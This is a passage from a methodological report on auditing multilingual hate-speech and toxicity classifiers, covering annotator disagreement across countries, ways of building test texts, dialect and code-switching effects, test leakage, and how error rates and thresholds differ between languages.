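A model can match one country's labels better than another's simply because the share of texts it flags is closer to that country's. In Multi3Hate, the American panel labelled 51% of the memes hateful, the Indian panel 60% and the Chinese panel 63%. A program that labelled every meme harmless, whatever its content, would seem to have an American bias because it would match 49% of the American labels, 40% of the Indian ones and 37% of the Chinese ones.

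GPT-4o's accuracy was 7 points lower against Chinese labels than against American ones, but leniency alone could produce a gap of up to 12 points. The gap for Indian labels was almost 13 points, and leniency could account for at most 9. The Indian result is therefore better evidence that the model's labels differed from the panel's on which memes were hateful.

To separate the two explanations, auditors should report how often the model and each country's annotators flag texts, along with the model's miss rate and false-positive rate against each country's labels. If the model produces scores, auditors can also calculate its AUC against each country's labels, since AUC does not depend on the flagging threshold.

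With newer models, leniency can tilt results towards a different country. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three from Chinese developers, with five American and five mainland Chinese annotators. They rated 626 AI-generated images of food, fashion and architecture on a five-point scale. The answers depended on local taste. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China see it as fresh and reliable. Annotators from the same country agreed closely with one another (alphas of 0.86 and 0.74), but the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.12).

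On average, the models' ratings were 1.37 points away from the American ratings and 1.03 points away from the Chinese ones. All of this difference came from the Chinese images, which the Americans often rated low. On the American images, the models were slightly closer to the American ratings (0.87 points away, compared with 1.10 for the Chinese ones). The models rarely used the bottom of the scale. Where the Americans' rating was 2 or lower, the models gave a 1 or 2 only 10–24% of the time, which brought them closer to the more generous Chinese panel. All six models, including the American ones, were closer to the Chinese ratings on the Chinese images, and the developer's country changed the result by only about 0.1 points.

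The researchers argue that part of the tilt is a real cultural preference, because it persisted when the models were told to answer as Americans. However, the models still gave few low ratings then, so leniency may explain more of the tilt than the researchers allow. The researchers also chose many of the items to divide the two panels. The results are therefore weak evidence that models have moved from American to Chinese standards on hate speech. They better support the conclusion that a model's apparent nationality can depend on which panel rated the test items more leniently.

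### Other reasons a model may match a group

Researchers have asked the same question about race, gender and education, and their answers conflict. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) describes one study that found models' judgements were closest to those of white people and women, and another that used the same dataset and found no closer match with women. A third study, NLPositionality, found that GPT-4's hate-speech labels were closest to those of Asian Americans.

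One reason for such conflicts is that annotators in different groups often label different texts. Suppose a model matches women and men equally often, on 85% of clear posts and 55% of ambiguous ones. If 80% of the posts women label are clear, but only 50% of the posts men label are, the model will match women 79% of the time and men 70%. The 9-point gap comes entirely from how the project distributed the posts.

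The selection of annotators can also skew a comparison between groups. A small group may happen to include a few very strict annotators, and a model trained to avoid offensive content will tend to agree with strict people. A group whose members disagree is also harder to match, because its average rating is less stable. In either case, the gap between groups may disappear or reverse in a dataset with different annotators.

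Alipour and colleagues compared ratings by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 219,359 human ratings of offensive or hateful language from five datasets. The only racial or gender gap that appeared in all five was that the models' ratings correlated less with those of Black annotators than with those of white annotators. The size of this gap varied greatly. For GPT-4o mini, the correlations were 0.42 for Black annotators and 0.67 for white annotators in one dataset, but 0.42 and 0.47 in another. Other gaps changed direction between datasets. For example, the models were closer to Hispanic than to white annotators in SBIC, but closer to white annotators in two other datasets.

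The researchers then tried to predict whether a model would give the same rating as a particular annotator. Knowing the dataset and the annotator's gender and ethnicity barely helped, with a pseudo-*R*² of 0.015 (a rough measure of how well a statistical model fits, where 0 means that the predictors add nothing). It rose to 0.213 when they added how much people disagreed about the text, how strict the annotator was, how closely the annotator agreed with others in the same group, and the annotator's rating itself. Part of this increase comes from including the rating. The estimated gap between Black and white annotators grew after these adjustments, with the coefficient for Black annotators moving from −0.071 to −0.118.

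*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) reports more reassuring results. The researchers compared three models with human ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and politeness in four datasets. Disagreement among annotators was by far the best predictor of whether a model would match one of them. Differences by race, gender and education were small, with estimated probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, and changed direction between datasets. The researchers conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern.

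That conclusion goes too far, because Brown and colleagues put all non-white annotators into one category. Both teams used the NLPositionality data, in which Alipour and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's labels correlated at 0.66 with those of white annotators, 0.65 with those of Asian annotators and 0.41 with those of Black annotators. Combining Asian and Black annotators can hide most of the gap in correlation between white and Black annotators.

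Neither study tested countries, and both used only English texts. NLPositionality does little to fill this gap, although 1,082 volunteers from more than ten countries rated its 299 texts online. Saakyan and colleagues found that 97% of the raters they could use belonged to one cultural zone, a group of countries whose people give similar answers in the World Values Survey. Only nine texts had enough ratings from different parts of the world to compare.

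Saakyan and colleagues searched for datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from, and found eight. Using a statistical model that accounted for how strict each rater was and how harmful each item was, they tested whether raters' cultural zone helped explain their ratings beyond age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. It did in six of the eight datasets, including CREHate and D3CODE, but the effect was small. Adding cultural zone reduced the unexplained differences between raters by about 5% on average, and by about 1% in CREHate.

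Countries may still disagree about particular items. The model tests whether people in one zone rate everything more strictly, so it can miss two zones that are equally strict but object to different things. To look for such differences, the researchers sorted countries into four broad groups by their values and counted the items that only one group would probably consider unsafe. These made up 11–14% of the items in most datasets that allowed the comparison. For example, one CREHate post praised Uganda for fighting "violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from one group of countries called it hateful, compared with one of five from another. Many of these splits are based on only a few raters, and the share fell to about 3% when the researchers required stronger evidence.

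To test which countries' judgements the labels match, an audit needs to give every country's coders the same texts, use a statistical model with separate terms for each coder and text, and check whether a gap between countries appears in more than one dataset. It also needs to examine the disputed texts, because the average difference between two countries can be close to zero even when they object to different posts.

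### Disagreement within a country

A national majority can be the wrong standard when people in the country are deeply divided, as with trust in the news. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, had three models rate 27 American and 20 German news outlets by name. They compared the results with expert ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and with surveys that reported each political camp separately. The table gives the range of credibility correlations across the three models, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

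| Compared with | Correlation with the models' credibility ratings |
|---|---|
| **American outlets** | |
| Experts | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Public as a whole | 0.08 to 0.26 |
| Democrats | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Independents | −0.05 to 0.14 |
| Republicans | −0.24 to −0.01 |
| **German outlets** | |
| Experts | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Liberal left | 0.45 to 0.78 |
| Conservative right | 0.20 to 0.51 |
| People who reject mainstream media | 0.17 to 0.43 |

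An auditor who used only the American average would see that the models match the public poorly, but would miss that they match Democrats better than Republicans. With 27 outlets, correlations as weak as those for Republicans could easily be due to chance. The camps agreed much more about which way an outlet leans. The models' ratings of German outlets' political bias had a correlation of at least 0.89 with every camp's ratings.

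The models may match Democrats more closely because they learned the experts' ratings, not because they favour Democrats. The experts' credibility ratings correlated at 0.72 with those of Democrats and −0.47 with those of Republicans, so a model that followed the experts would also look closer to Democrats. One of the models, GPT-OSS 120B, named Media Bias/Fact Check or another of the rating sources in 1.8% of its explanations. Media Bias/Fact Check designed its left–right scale mainly for American politics, so a close match with its ratings of German outlets' bias is weak evidence that a model understands German politics.

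The same problem is larger in Arabic, because an auditor might treat more than twenty countries as one culture. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers from Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria to rate how culturally appropriate chatbot answers were, from 1 to 5. Three people, usually from different countries, rated each of 9,738 answers and explained their ratings. Each of the 50 most disputed answers received both a 1 and a 5, and in almost every case both raters gave coherent reasons. Most often, one rater wanted the answer to take an explicit Arab-Islamic position and the other wanted a balanced account. Agreement was lowest on politics and gender.

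These ratings were of chatbot answers, not posts, and each answer had only about one rater per country, so disagreement between countries can't be separated from disagreement between individuals. But the example shows how averaging can hide disagreement. If the third rater chose 3, the average is also 3, which on this scale means "neutral or context-dependent". A model that rated the answer 3 would seem to match Arabic speakers perfectly, although two of the three raters held strong and opposite views. For texts like these, an auditor should report how many people chose each rating and their reasons.

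## Building test texts in each language

Once an auditor has found coders for each language, the coders need texts to label. These can be translations of a single set, cases that native speakers write to a common plan, or random samples of real posts. Translations are the easiest to compare across languages, but they don't read like what people naturally write. Cases written to a plan are more natural and still fairly comparable, but their mix of hateful and harmless texts is artificial. Random samples reflect the real mix, but they contain very little hate, so coders must label many posts to find enough of it.

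### Translated texts

Translation keeps the content the same, so any difference in accuracy must come from the language or the quality of the translation. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,500 claims, half of them false, in eight languages. Every model judged the claims better in English than it did, on average, in the other languages. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.86 in English and 0.52 in Arabic, barely better than guessing. Factual claims are well suited to translation because a true claim stays true in any language.

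Translation can change whether a sentence is hateful. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, warn that translation systems can add, amplify or obscure toxicity. If an insult becomes a mild remark in Turkish, a model that correctly labels the Turkish text harmless will be marked wrong under the original English label. Native speakers therefore need to relabel the translations. A more expensive option is transcreation, in which people rewrite each text for the local setting.

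Translation can also remove some of the most harmful material. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tests safety filters for image generators with prompts in several English dialects. The researchers wanted 200 harmful prompts per category, but some categories fell short, partly because of refusals to translate sexual or violent content. They kept only the prompts available in all five dialects, so a prompt refused in one was dropped from all of them.

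A translated test may also overstate the performance of a model trained on translations. Qwen3Guard's developers used machine translation to produce some of its training samples, so translated test sentences probably resemble its training data more than ordinary posts do.

### Functional test suites

A functional test suite consists of short cases that each check one ability. The best known is HateCheck, which Röttger and others published for English in 2021. They chose the abilities by interviewing staff at non-governmental organisations and reviewing research on hate speech. Many hateful cases have a harmless counterpart that shares a word. For example, "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless, while "That's only natural for a queer like you" is hateful. A model that flags both is probably reacting to the word alone.

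Because each test case checks one ability, the results help to explain a model's errors. Sabadin and colleagues describe how four systems, including two commercial moderation services, performed in 2021. The systems correctly labelled only 18–40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all of those with swear words. Their training data probably contained plenty of friendly swearing and few reclaimed slurs.

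Multilingual HateCheck (2022) extended the method to ten more languages, and Sabadin and colleagues used it to compare their five systems. Native-speaking experts wrote the hateful and harmless cases in each language. Because the tests follow the same plan across languages, an auditor can compare, for example, how often a model wrongly flags quoted hate in French and in Arabic.

Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) built *SEAHateCheck*, a test suite for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, by combining translation with native writing. They started with 655 English templates from HateCheck, which are sentences with a gap for a group's name. Language models translated the templates, and two native speakers per language corrected or replaced the results. Local experts then used each country's laws to choose the groups. The Philippine and Vietnamese lists include people living with HIV, for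 example, and only the Thai list includes vulnerable workers.

After filling in the templates, the team had three native speakers label each of 16,415 sentences. The team kept the 13,579 sentences that all three speakers gave the intended label and found natural and clear. This makes the labels very reliable, but it also removes the disputed cases, so a good score is only weak evidence that a model handles such cases well.

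Ng and colleagues tested twelve models before giving any of them extra training. The average F1 was 0.78 in Vietnamese, 0.74 in Indonesian, 0.71 in Thai and 0.67 in Tagalog. However, the four strongest models all did worst in Thai. OpenAI's o3, the best of them, scored 0.80 in Thai and 0.83 in Tagalog. An auditor therefore can't assume that the model under audit is weakest in the same language as most models.

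The models recognised threats and slurs well. They did worst on harmless sentences that quote or mention hate to condemn it. Training the open models on labelled social media posts often improved these results, but many still scored below chance.

Sentences built from one template are not independent tests, because a model that misreads the template will probably misread most of them. Thousands of such sentences can therefore make results look more precise than they are. To account for this, Sabadin and colleagues resampled whole templates rather than single sentences when they calculated margins of error.

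Writing cases with a language model is cheaper but less reliable. Ng and colleagues had one write 19,802 more colloquial cases, and native speakers checked 100 in each language. On average, 72% met every criterion, but only 61% did in Tagalog. In Indonesian, the checkers judged that fewer than half the cases tested the intended ability. If nobody checks such cases, the test will be worst in the languages the generating model handles least well, and the auditor may blame the audited model for the test's flaws.

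### Random samples of real posts

Test suites cannot show how common hate is on a real platform or how many of a model's flags would be right there. About two-thirds of the sentences in SEAHateCheck are hateful, while *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that on average only 0.7% of the tweets it sampled were. *HateDay* drew random samples from all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, with 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, giving 720,000 labels.

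The team then ran hate-speech detectors on these tweets, on the datasets researchers normally use, and on the HateCheck suites. They measured average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is 100% for a perfect ranking. Across all models and samples, it was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the usual datasets and 9.4% on the day of tweets. The table gives the results for Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring service.

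| Language | HateCheck suites | Usual research datasets | Random day of tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| German | 96.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Arabic | 89.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% |

On the test suites the six languages look much alike, but on real tweets the French score is almost four times the English one.

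Much of the fall from 87.2% to 9.4% occurs because hateful posts are rarer in the HateDay samples. Ranking posts at random gives an average precision about equal to the share of hateful posts, so it would score about 67% on a suite that is two-thirds hateful and 0.7% on an average HateDay sample. Likewise, the model in the earlier worked example, whose flags were right 44% of the time, would be right only about 5% of the time if 0.7% of posts were hateful. The same problem affects comparisons between countries. The best score was 42.9% for Indian tweets and 12.3% for American ones, but the Indian sample also had more than three times as much hate.

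The team also found that if moderators reviewed the 10% of tweets that the best model scored highest, they would find 70–90% of the hate in most samples, but only about 40% in Turkish. In most samples, that is a miss rate of 10–30% with a false-positive rate just under 10%. The models therefore ranked tweets much better than an average precision of 9.4% suggests, though moderators would still spend nearly all their time on harmless tweets.

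The random samples also revealed faults that do not show up in the usual datasets. On average, 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. In two-thirds of the samples, political hate was much more common than its share of research datasets would suggest. Models did better where research datasets covered the groups that people actually attacked (correlation 0.76 across the twelve samples), but the number of labelled examples was not significantly linked to performance. This suggests that anyone building a suite should first look at a random sample to see which groups to include.

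The results come from one platform on one day, and the general models were small ones from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The differences between kinds of test material should matter for newer models too, because hate is still rare in ordinary posts.

The main drawback of random samples is that they contain few hateful posts. The Kenyan sample had 31. If a model missed half of those, the 95% margin of error on its miss rate would be about 18 percentage points. At the Kenyan sample's rate of hateful tweets, an auditor would have to label about 130,000 tweets to find 200 hateful ones. Searching for keywords or labelling only what the model scores highly would be faster, but it would leave out the hate that the keywords or the model fail to catch, so the miss rate would look too low. A functional suite is usually better for comparing languages and finding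 the causes of errors, and a random sample is usually better for estimating false alarms and totals.

### Collections in African languages and Bangla

Most hate-speech datasets consist of real posts that researchers chose because they were likely to be hateful. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets in 15 African languages this way, mostly by searching for keywords. They asked native speakers for hateful and abusive words, and social media influencers asked their followers for more. Most of the Hausa tweets in a pilot were still harmless, because some keywords had more than one meaning. *Aboki*, for instance, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A word list or a translated test would easily miss this difference.

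Native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's F1 ranged from 0.46 in Tigrinya to 0.75 in Yorùbá. Adding 20 labelled examples raised its F1 from 0.53 to 0.76 in Twi, but only from 0.57 to 0.58 in Hausa. A much smaller model trained on the data from all 15 languages beat GPT-4o with 20 examples in 12 of them. In Hausa, the smaller model scored 0.78 and GPT-4o scored 0.59. GPT-4o did better than the smaller model in Yorùbá, for which the training data contained very few hateful tweets.

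The tweets and labels also differ between languages, so these scores are not a reliable ranking of the languages. Native speakers picked the Kinyarwanda and Twi tweets by hand, while much of the Swahili data came from older datasets. Chance-corrected agreement among annotators was 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and isiZulu but only 0.46 in Tigrinya and Somali. Some of GPT-4o's apparent errors in Tigrinya may therefore come from uncertain reference labels.

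In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) tested 17 models, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0, on 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. The models chose from six labels, such as "offensive", "harmful" and "violence". None reached the study's highest performance class, which required an F1 of at least 0.85, sound reasons and stable answers. Several models gave convincing reasons for wrong labels, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that a label is right.

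The researchers deliberately chose labels that overlap, and dropping "offensive" improved accuracy more than dropping any other label. Some of the errors therefore come from confusing one kind of hateful comment with another, which matters less to a user who only wants to separate hateful comments from harmless ones. The study had no matching English test, so it is evidence that these models label Bangla poorly, but not that they label it worse than English.

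Hasan and colleagues also changed the identity that the prompt gave the annotator. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31% of its labels depending on whether the prompt called the annotator a journalist. This tests how stable a model's labels are under different instructions. Testing whether the model treats comments about journalists differently would require changing the comment instead.

### Dialects

Research on dialect bias in hate-speech labels largely began with a 2019 study of African American English by Sap and others. They traced models' over-flagging of the dialect partly to training data in which its features were correlated with toxic labels. Sabadin and colleagues cite a study by Davidson and others, also from 2019, that found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. In 2022, Sap and others found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs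 were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A test set for a dialect therefore needs labels from people who speak it.

*DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to false news in 50 English dialects. It used a program with 189 grammatical rules to rewrite items from existing datasets, for example changing "will join forces" to "finna join forces". Classifiers trained only on Standard American English then labelled the rewritten items. For items written by people, F1 fell by 1.4 to 3.6 points in nine of the ten classifiers. For items written by AI, F1 stayed the same or rose slightly.

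The researchers also examined 31,189 errors caused by the dialect versions. About 87% were true items wrongly flagged as false, and in most of these the classifier was more than 95% confident, so a higher threshold would have prevented few of them. But the type of error depended on the training. In 33 of the 50 dialects, classifiers trained only on standard English missed more of the human-written false items, while those also trained on dialect versions tended to flag more true items. The study reports conflicting figures for small general models, giving Mistral-7B an F1 of 78.3% but also reporting that it missed 99.3% of the false items in dialect.

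Nobody who speaks these dialects wrote the test items. Lucas and colleagues argue that real dialect would be harder for the classifiers because it also differs in vocabulary and style, so the true losses are probably larger. They could also be smaller, because some of the rewritten text is odd in ways that real speech may not be. For example, one rule changed "Our democracy is" to "Our democracys are". Settling this would require false news written by dialect speakers, and according to the study no such dataset exists.

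### Mixed languages, Latin script and reclaimed words

Mustafa and Wu, in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks and found that the tools for testing safety systems often fail to capture linguistic variation. Code-switching, or mixing languages, is the clearest example. Sabadin and colleagues report that most safety evaluations contain no mixed-language text. SEAHateCheck has no cases designed to test code-switching because its translators preferred sentences in one language. Yet Ng and colleagues note that people in Southeast Asia often mix languages to evade moderation. They also give code-switching as one reason for the low Tagalog scores, but it can't explain much of the gap because the test suite largely leaves it out.

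Even collections of real posts can leave out messages that mix languages. AfriHate's annotators set aside tweets that were not in the target language, and a message that is half Hausa and half English may not clearly belong to either language. Auditors should therefore keep mixed-language posts as a separate group. They can also write each case in one language and again in the mixture that local people use, keeping the content the same.

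For languages that people write in two scripts, such as Hindi and Moroccan Arabic, auditors can test the same sentence in both. If a model labels the sentence correctly in one script and wrongly in the other, the auditor knows that the content did not cause the error. A Hindi score based on one script is weak evidence of how well the model will label posts in the other.

A shared plan for testing reclaimed slurs can fail because languages differ in which slurs people have reclaimed. Ng and colleagues dropped this test after finding no reclaimed slurs to use in the languages they were testing. Where such words exist, the people who use them are the best ones to write and label the test cases. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which a toxicity-scoring service rated many American drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because it scored friendly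 mock insults as real ones. But members of a community may disagree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that attitudes to reclaimed language vary and that automated moderation does not capture this variation. For these cases, keeping every annotator's label is better than relying on a single correct one.

### When test texts leak into training data

A model may do well on a public test set because its training data included the texts and labels. HateCheck has been public since 2021, and the AfriHate and HateDay data are also online. Translating a set may not solve the problem, because a model that has learned HateCheck's English cases may recognise SEAHateCheck's translations of the same templates. Leakage can also create a false gap between languages. If the English version of a test has been copied more widely than the others, memorisation will raise the English score most.

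An auditor can check whether a model has memorised public test cases by writing new cases to the same plan, keeping them private, and comparing the model's scores on the two sets. A much higher score on the public cases suggests memorisation, as long as native speakers find the two sets equally difficult. GPT-4's lower accuracy on CREHate's newly collected posts fits this pattern, although those posts may have been harder. For random samples, the auditor can use posts written after the model's training data ends.

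Texts can also leak within a project, when an auditor uses some of them to choose a threshold or train a correction and the rest to test it. If the English version of a claim is in the first group and the Arabic version is in the second, the test is no longer independent. Ahmad and colleagues avoided this by splitting the claims once and keeping every translation of a claim in the same group. Sentences made from one template should also be kept together, as should dialect versions of one post.

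## Measuring the error gap between languages

Once the test texts and human labels are ready, an auditor runs the model on every text and compares its error rates across languages. Sabadin and colleagues did this for five open systems in eleven languages. Their results are a useful worked example because anyone who saw only half of them would conclude that the worst-served language was the best served.

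### Why an audit needs both error rates

The researchers took hateful and harmless sentences from HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck. The hateful ones, 138–145 per language, contain no slurs, swear words or open insults. The harmless ones resemble hate, for example because they quote it or name a minority group. The five systems were a word list, a toxicity classifier, the smallest and largest Qwen3Guard models, and PolyGuard, a guard model trained in 17 languages, including all eleven in the test. The table gives the results of the two larger guard models in six of the languages.

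| Language | Large Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Large Qwen3Guard: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

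Comparing languages requires both false-positive and miss rates, because false positives alone would make Hindi speakers look the best treated. The large Qwen3Guard model flagged 19.9% of harmless Hindi sentences, the lowest rate among the eleven languages, but it also missed 77.1% of hateful ones, the highest rate. Because it flagged hateful sentences only slightly more often (22.9%) than harmless ones, a flag in Hindi is almost no evidence that a sentence is hateful. In English, it flagged 91.4% of hateful sentences and 26.2% of harmless ones. PolyGuard and the small Qwen3Guard model also had their lowest false-positive rate and highest miss rate in Hindi.

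Reporting only misses can mislead in the same way. The toxicity classifier missed just 18.6% of the hateful Hindi sentences, but it also flagged 57.7% of the harmless ones, so much of its success came from flagging most sentences of either kind. This weakens Sabadin and colleagues' reading of the low miss rate as a sign that the classifier can handle Hindi in Latin letters.

One safeguard is to ignore a low false-positive rate unless the model also catches a reasonable share of harmful content. *BabelSafe* highlights the best false-positive rates only among models that catch at least half of the unsafe texts. Applied to each language separately, this rule would disqualify the large Qwen3Guard model's Hindi result but not PolyGuard's, even though PolyGuard flagged 60.0% of the hateful Hindi sentences and 56.7% of the harmless ones. An auditor therefore also has to compare the two rates directly.

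Speakers of the same language can also suffer from both errors. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed almost three times as much hate in Arabic as in any other language except Hindi. Lowering its threshold for Arabic would catch more hate but flag even more harmless sentences.

General models can also miss more harmful content in one language than in another. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five of them label Urdu posts and their English translations. The models labelled 2.4–9.9% of the posts harmful in English but harmless in Urdu. This comparison needs no human labels, but without them it cannot show which label was right.

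### Better models can widen the gap

An error rate depends on how well a model separates hateful from harmless texts and on where its threshold is set. AUC measures only the separation. The next table compares the AUC of the three guard models with the balanced accuracy of the native speakers who labelled the same sentences when the suites were built. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences labelled correctly, and for yes-or-no labels it equals AUC.

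| | Small Qwen3Guard | Large Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other nine languages | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger models were much better in nine languages but hardly better in Arabic and Hindi. As a result, the difference between the highest and lowest AUC grew from 0.20 for the small Qwen3Guard model to 0.29 for the large one and 0.33 for PolyGuard. A platform that compared only average scores would choose a larger model without noticing that its Arabic and Hindi users would gain almost nothing. Native speakers did well on the sentences in both languages, so the sentences are readable.

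A developer's choice of base model can affect the error gap as much as the model's size does. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 decision models, which are language models trained to return a probability for each permitted answer. The models answered the same questions in 14 languages, on tasks ranging from school subjects to toxicity. In Tamil, all eight models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 were 13.6–17.8 points less accurate than in English, while the other 17 were only 2.9–5.7 points less accurate. An average over many models is therefore a poor guide to the gap in any one of them.

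Machine-translated tests can also hide part of the gap between languages. Du and colleagues tested models on the same questions translated by people and by a language model, and the models scored higher on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. On one task in Vietnamese, machine translation shrank the gap with English from 14.4 points to 5.0. The human-translated toxicity test showed some of the largest losses in the study, with accuracy 37 points lower in Swahili and 20 points lower in Thai than in English.

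Sabadin and colleagues' figures warrant some caution because two of the three researchers hold senior posts at Tuteliq, a harm-detection company, and the third advises it. They argue that systems should judge what a message does rather than which words it contains, and Tuteliq develops such systems. But the researchers released their code and each system's outputs, so others can check the numbers.

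More seriously, the guard models were not intended to judge hateful statements. This may explain why they missed so much, but it does not easily explain why the large Qwen3Guard model missed nine times as much in Hindi as in English, because the mismatch between model and task was the same in both languages.

The sentences are also artificial, and because they are not translations of one another, some languages may have harder ones. The English suite kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed, which probably made English look easier. Differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap in Arabic. They are a less likely explanation in Hindi, because native speakers scored 0.92 there, higher than in Mandarin or Dutch, yet the models did far better in those two languages. None of the eleven languages is low-resource (having very little text available), so gaps may be larger in languages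 that are.

The false-positive rates are weak evidence about ordinary posts, most of which do not resemble hate. On real tweets, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that trained models consistently ranked hateful tweets near the top. In every language, though, fully automatic removal would have either taken down many harmless tweets or missed a substantial share of the hateful ones.

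### How one threshold produces different errors

A model can separate hateful from harmless texts equally well in two languages and still make different errors in them. Suppose it gives four harmless and four hateful posts these scores:

| | Harmless posts | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Language A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 |
| Language B | 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 |

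Every hateful post scores higher than every harmless one in the same language, so the AUC is 1 in both. But all the scores in language B are 0.15 higher than in language A. With a threshold of 0.50, the model misses one hateful post in language A and wrongly flags one harmless post in language B. Thresholds of 0.42 for A and 0.57 for B would remove both errors.

This is much of what happened with the toxicity classifier, which gave harmless sentences far higher scores in Portuguese than in French. In languages where it flagged more harmless sentences, it tended to miss fewer hateful ones (a correlation of −0.73 across the eleven languages). Sabadin and colleagues treat a strong negative correlation as a warning that a system's errors depend on how high its scores are in each language or, for a word list, on how many of the language's words it contains. The word list's correlation was −0.91.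 A system with a weak correlation can still have very different error rates across languages. The small Qwen3Guard model's correlation was only −0.23, but it missed 15% of the hateful sentences in English and 72% in Hindi.

The clearest example with real posts is *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023), which used Google's Perspective API to score German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and machine translations of them into English. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. In a random sample of 10,000 tweets, the service's recommended threshold of 0.7 would have removed about ten times more tweets in German than in translation.

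To check whether translation had softened the tweets, the researchers also translated Italian tweets into English, and the scores hardly changed. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, although encyclopedia articles are seldom toxic in any language. A few exact scores recurred often in German and made up more than a tenth of the total, which suggests a technical fault rather than ruder users. The study had no human labels, so a false-positive rate cannot be calculated for either language, but it is strong evidence that the same score meant different things in German and English.

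Perspective API's Portuguese scores seem to have been too high as well. *From One to Many* (2024) translated 50 toxic English sentences into Portuguese and found that 34 of them scored higher in translation. The service will close after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Published cross-country comparisons of toxicity that relied on its scores will remain in use, and their German and Portuguese figures are suspect.

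Confidence thresholds also fail when a model stays too confident in a language it handles badly. Many systems accept a model's answer only when its confidence is above a set level and send the rest to a person. For each model, Du and colleagues found the level at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct, then applied it to the other languages. In Tamil, only 90.0% of the accepted answers were correct, which is twice the error rate in English. Accuracy in Tamil was 7.8 points lower than in English, but average confidence was only 5.0 points lower.

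A separate threshold for each language would fix only part of this, because the models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil (an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.90 in English). To get back to 95% accuracy in Tamil, a system could accept only 60% of the answers, compared with 85% in English, leaving people to handle the rest.

### Gaps that arise by chance

Audits often summarise their results as the gap between the best- and worst-served languages. This figure almost always overstates the true gap. Suppose a model misses exactly 10% of hateful texts in each of ten languages, and an auditor tests it on 100 hateful texts per language. By chance, it might miss six in one language and fifteen in another, and the auditor would report a gap of nine points when the true gap is zero. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this audit 20,000 times and found an average gap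 of 9.2 points. The table shows how the average gap depends on audit size when the true error rate is 10% in every language.

| Languages compared | 100 texts each | 200 texts each | 400 texts each | 800 texts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

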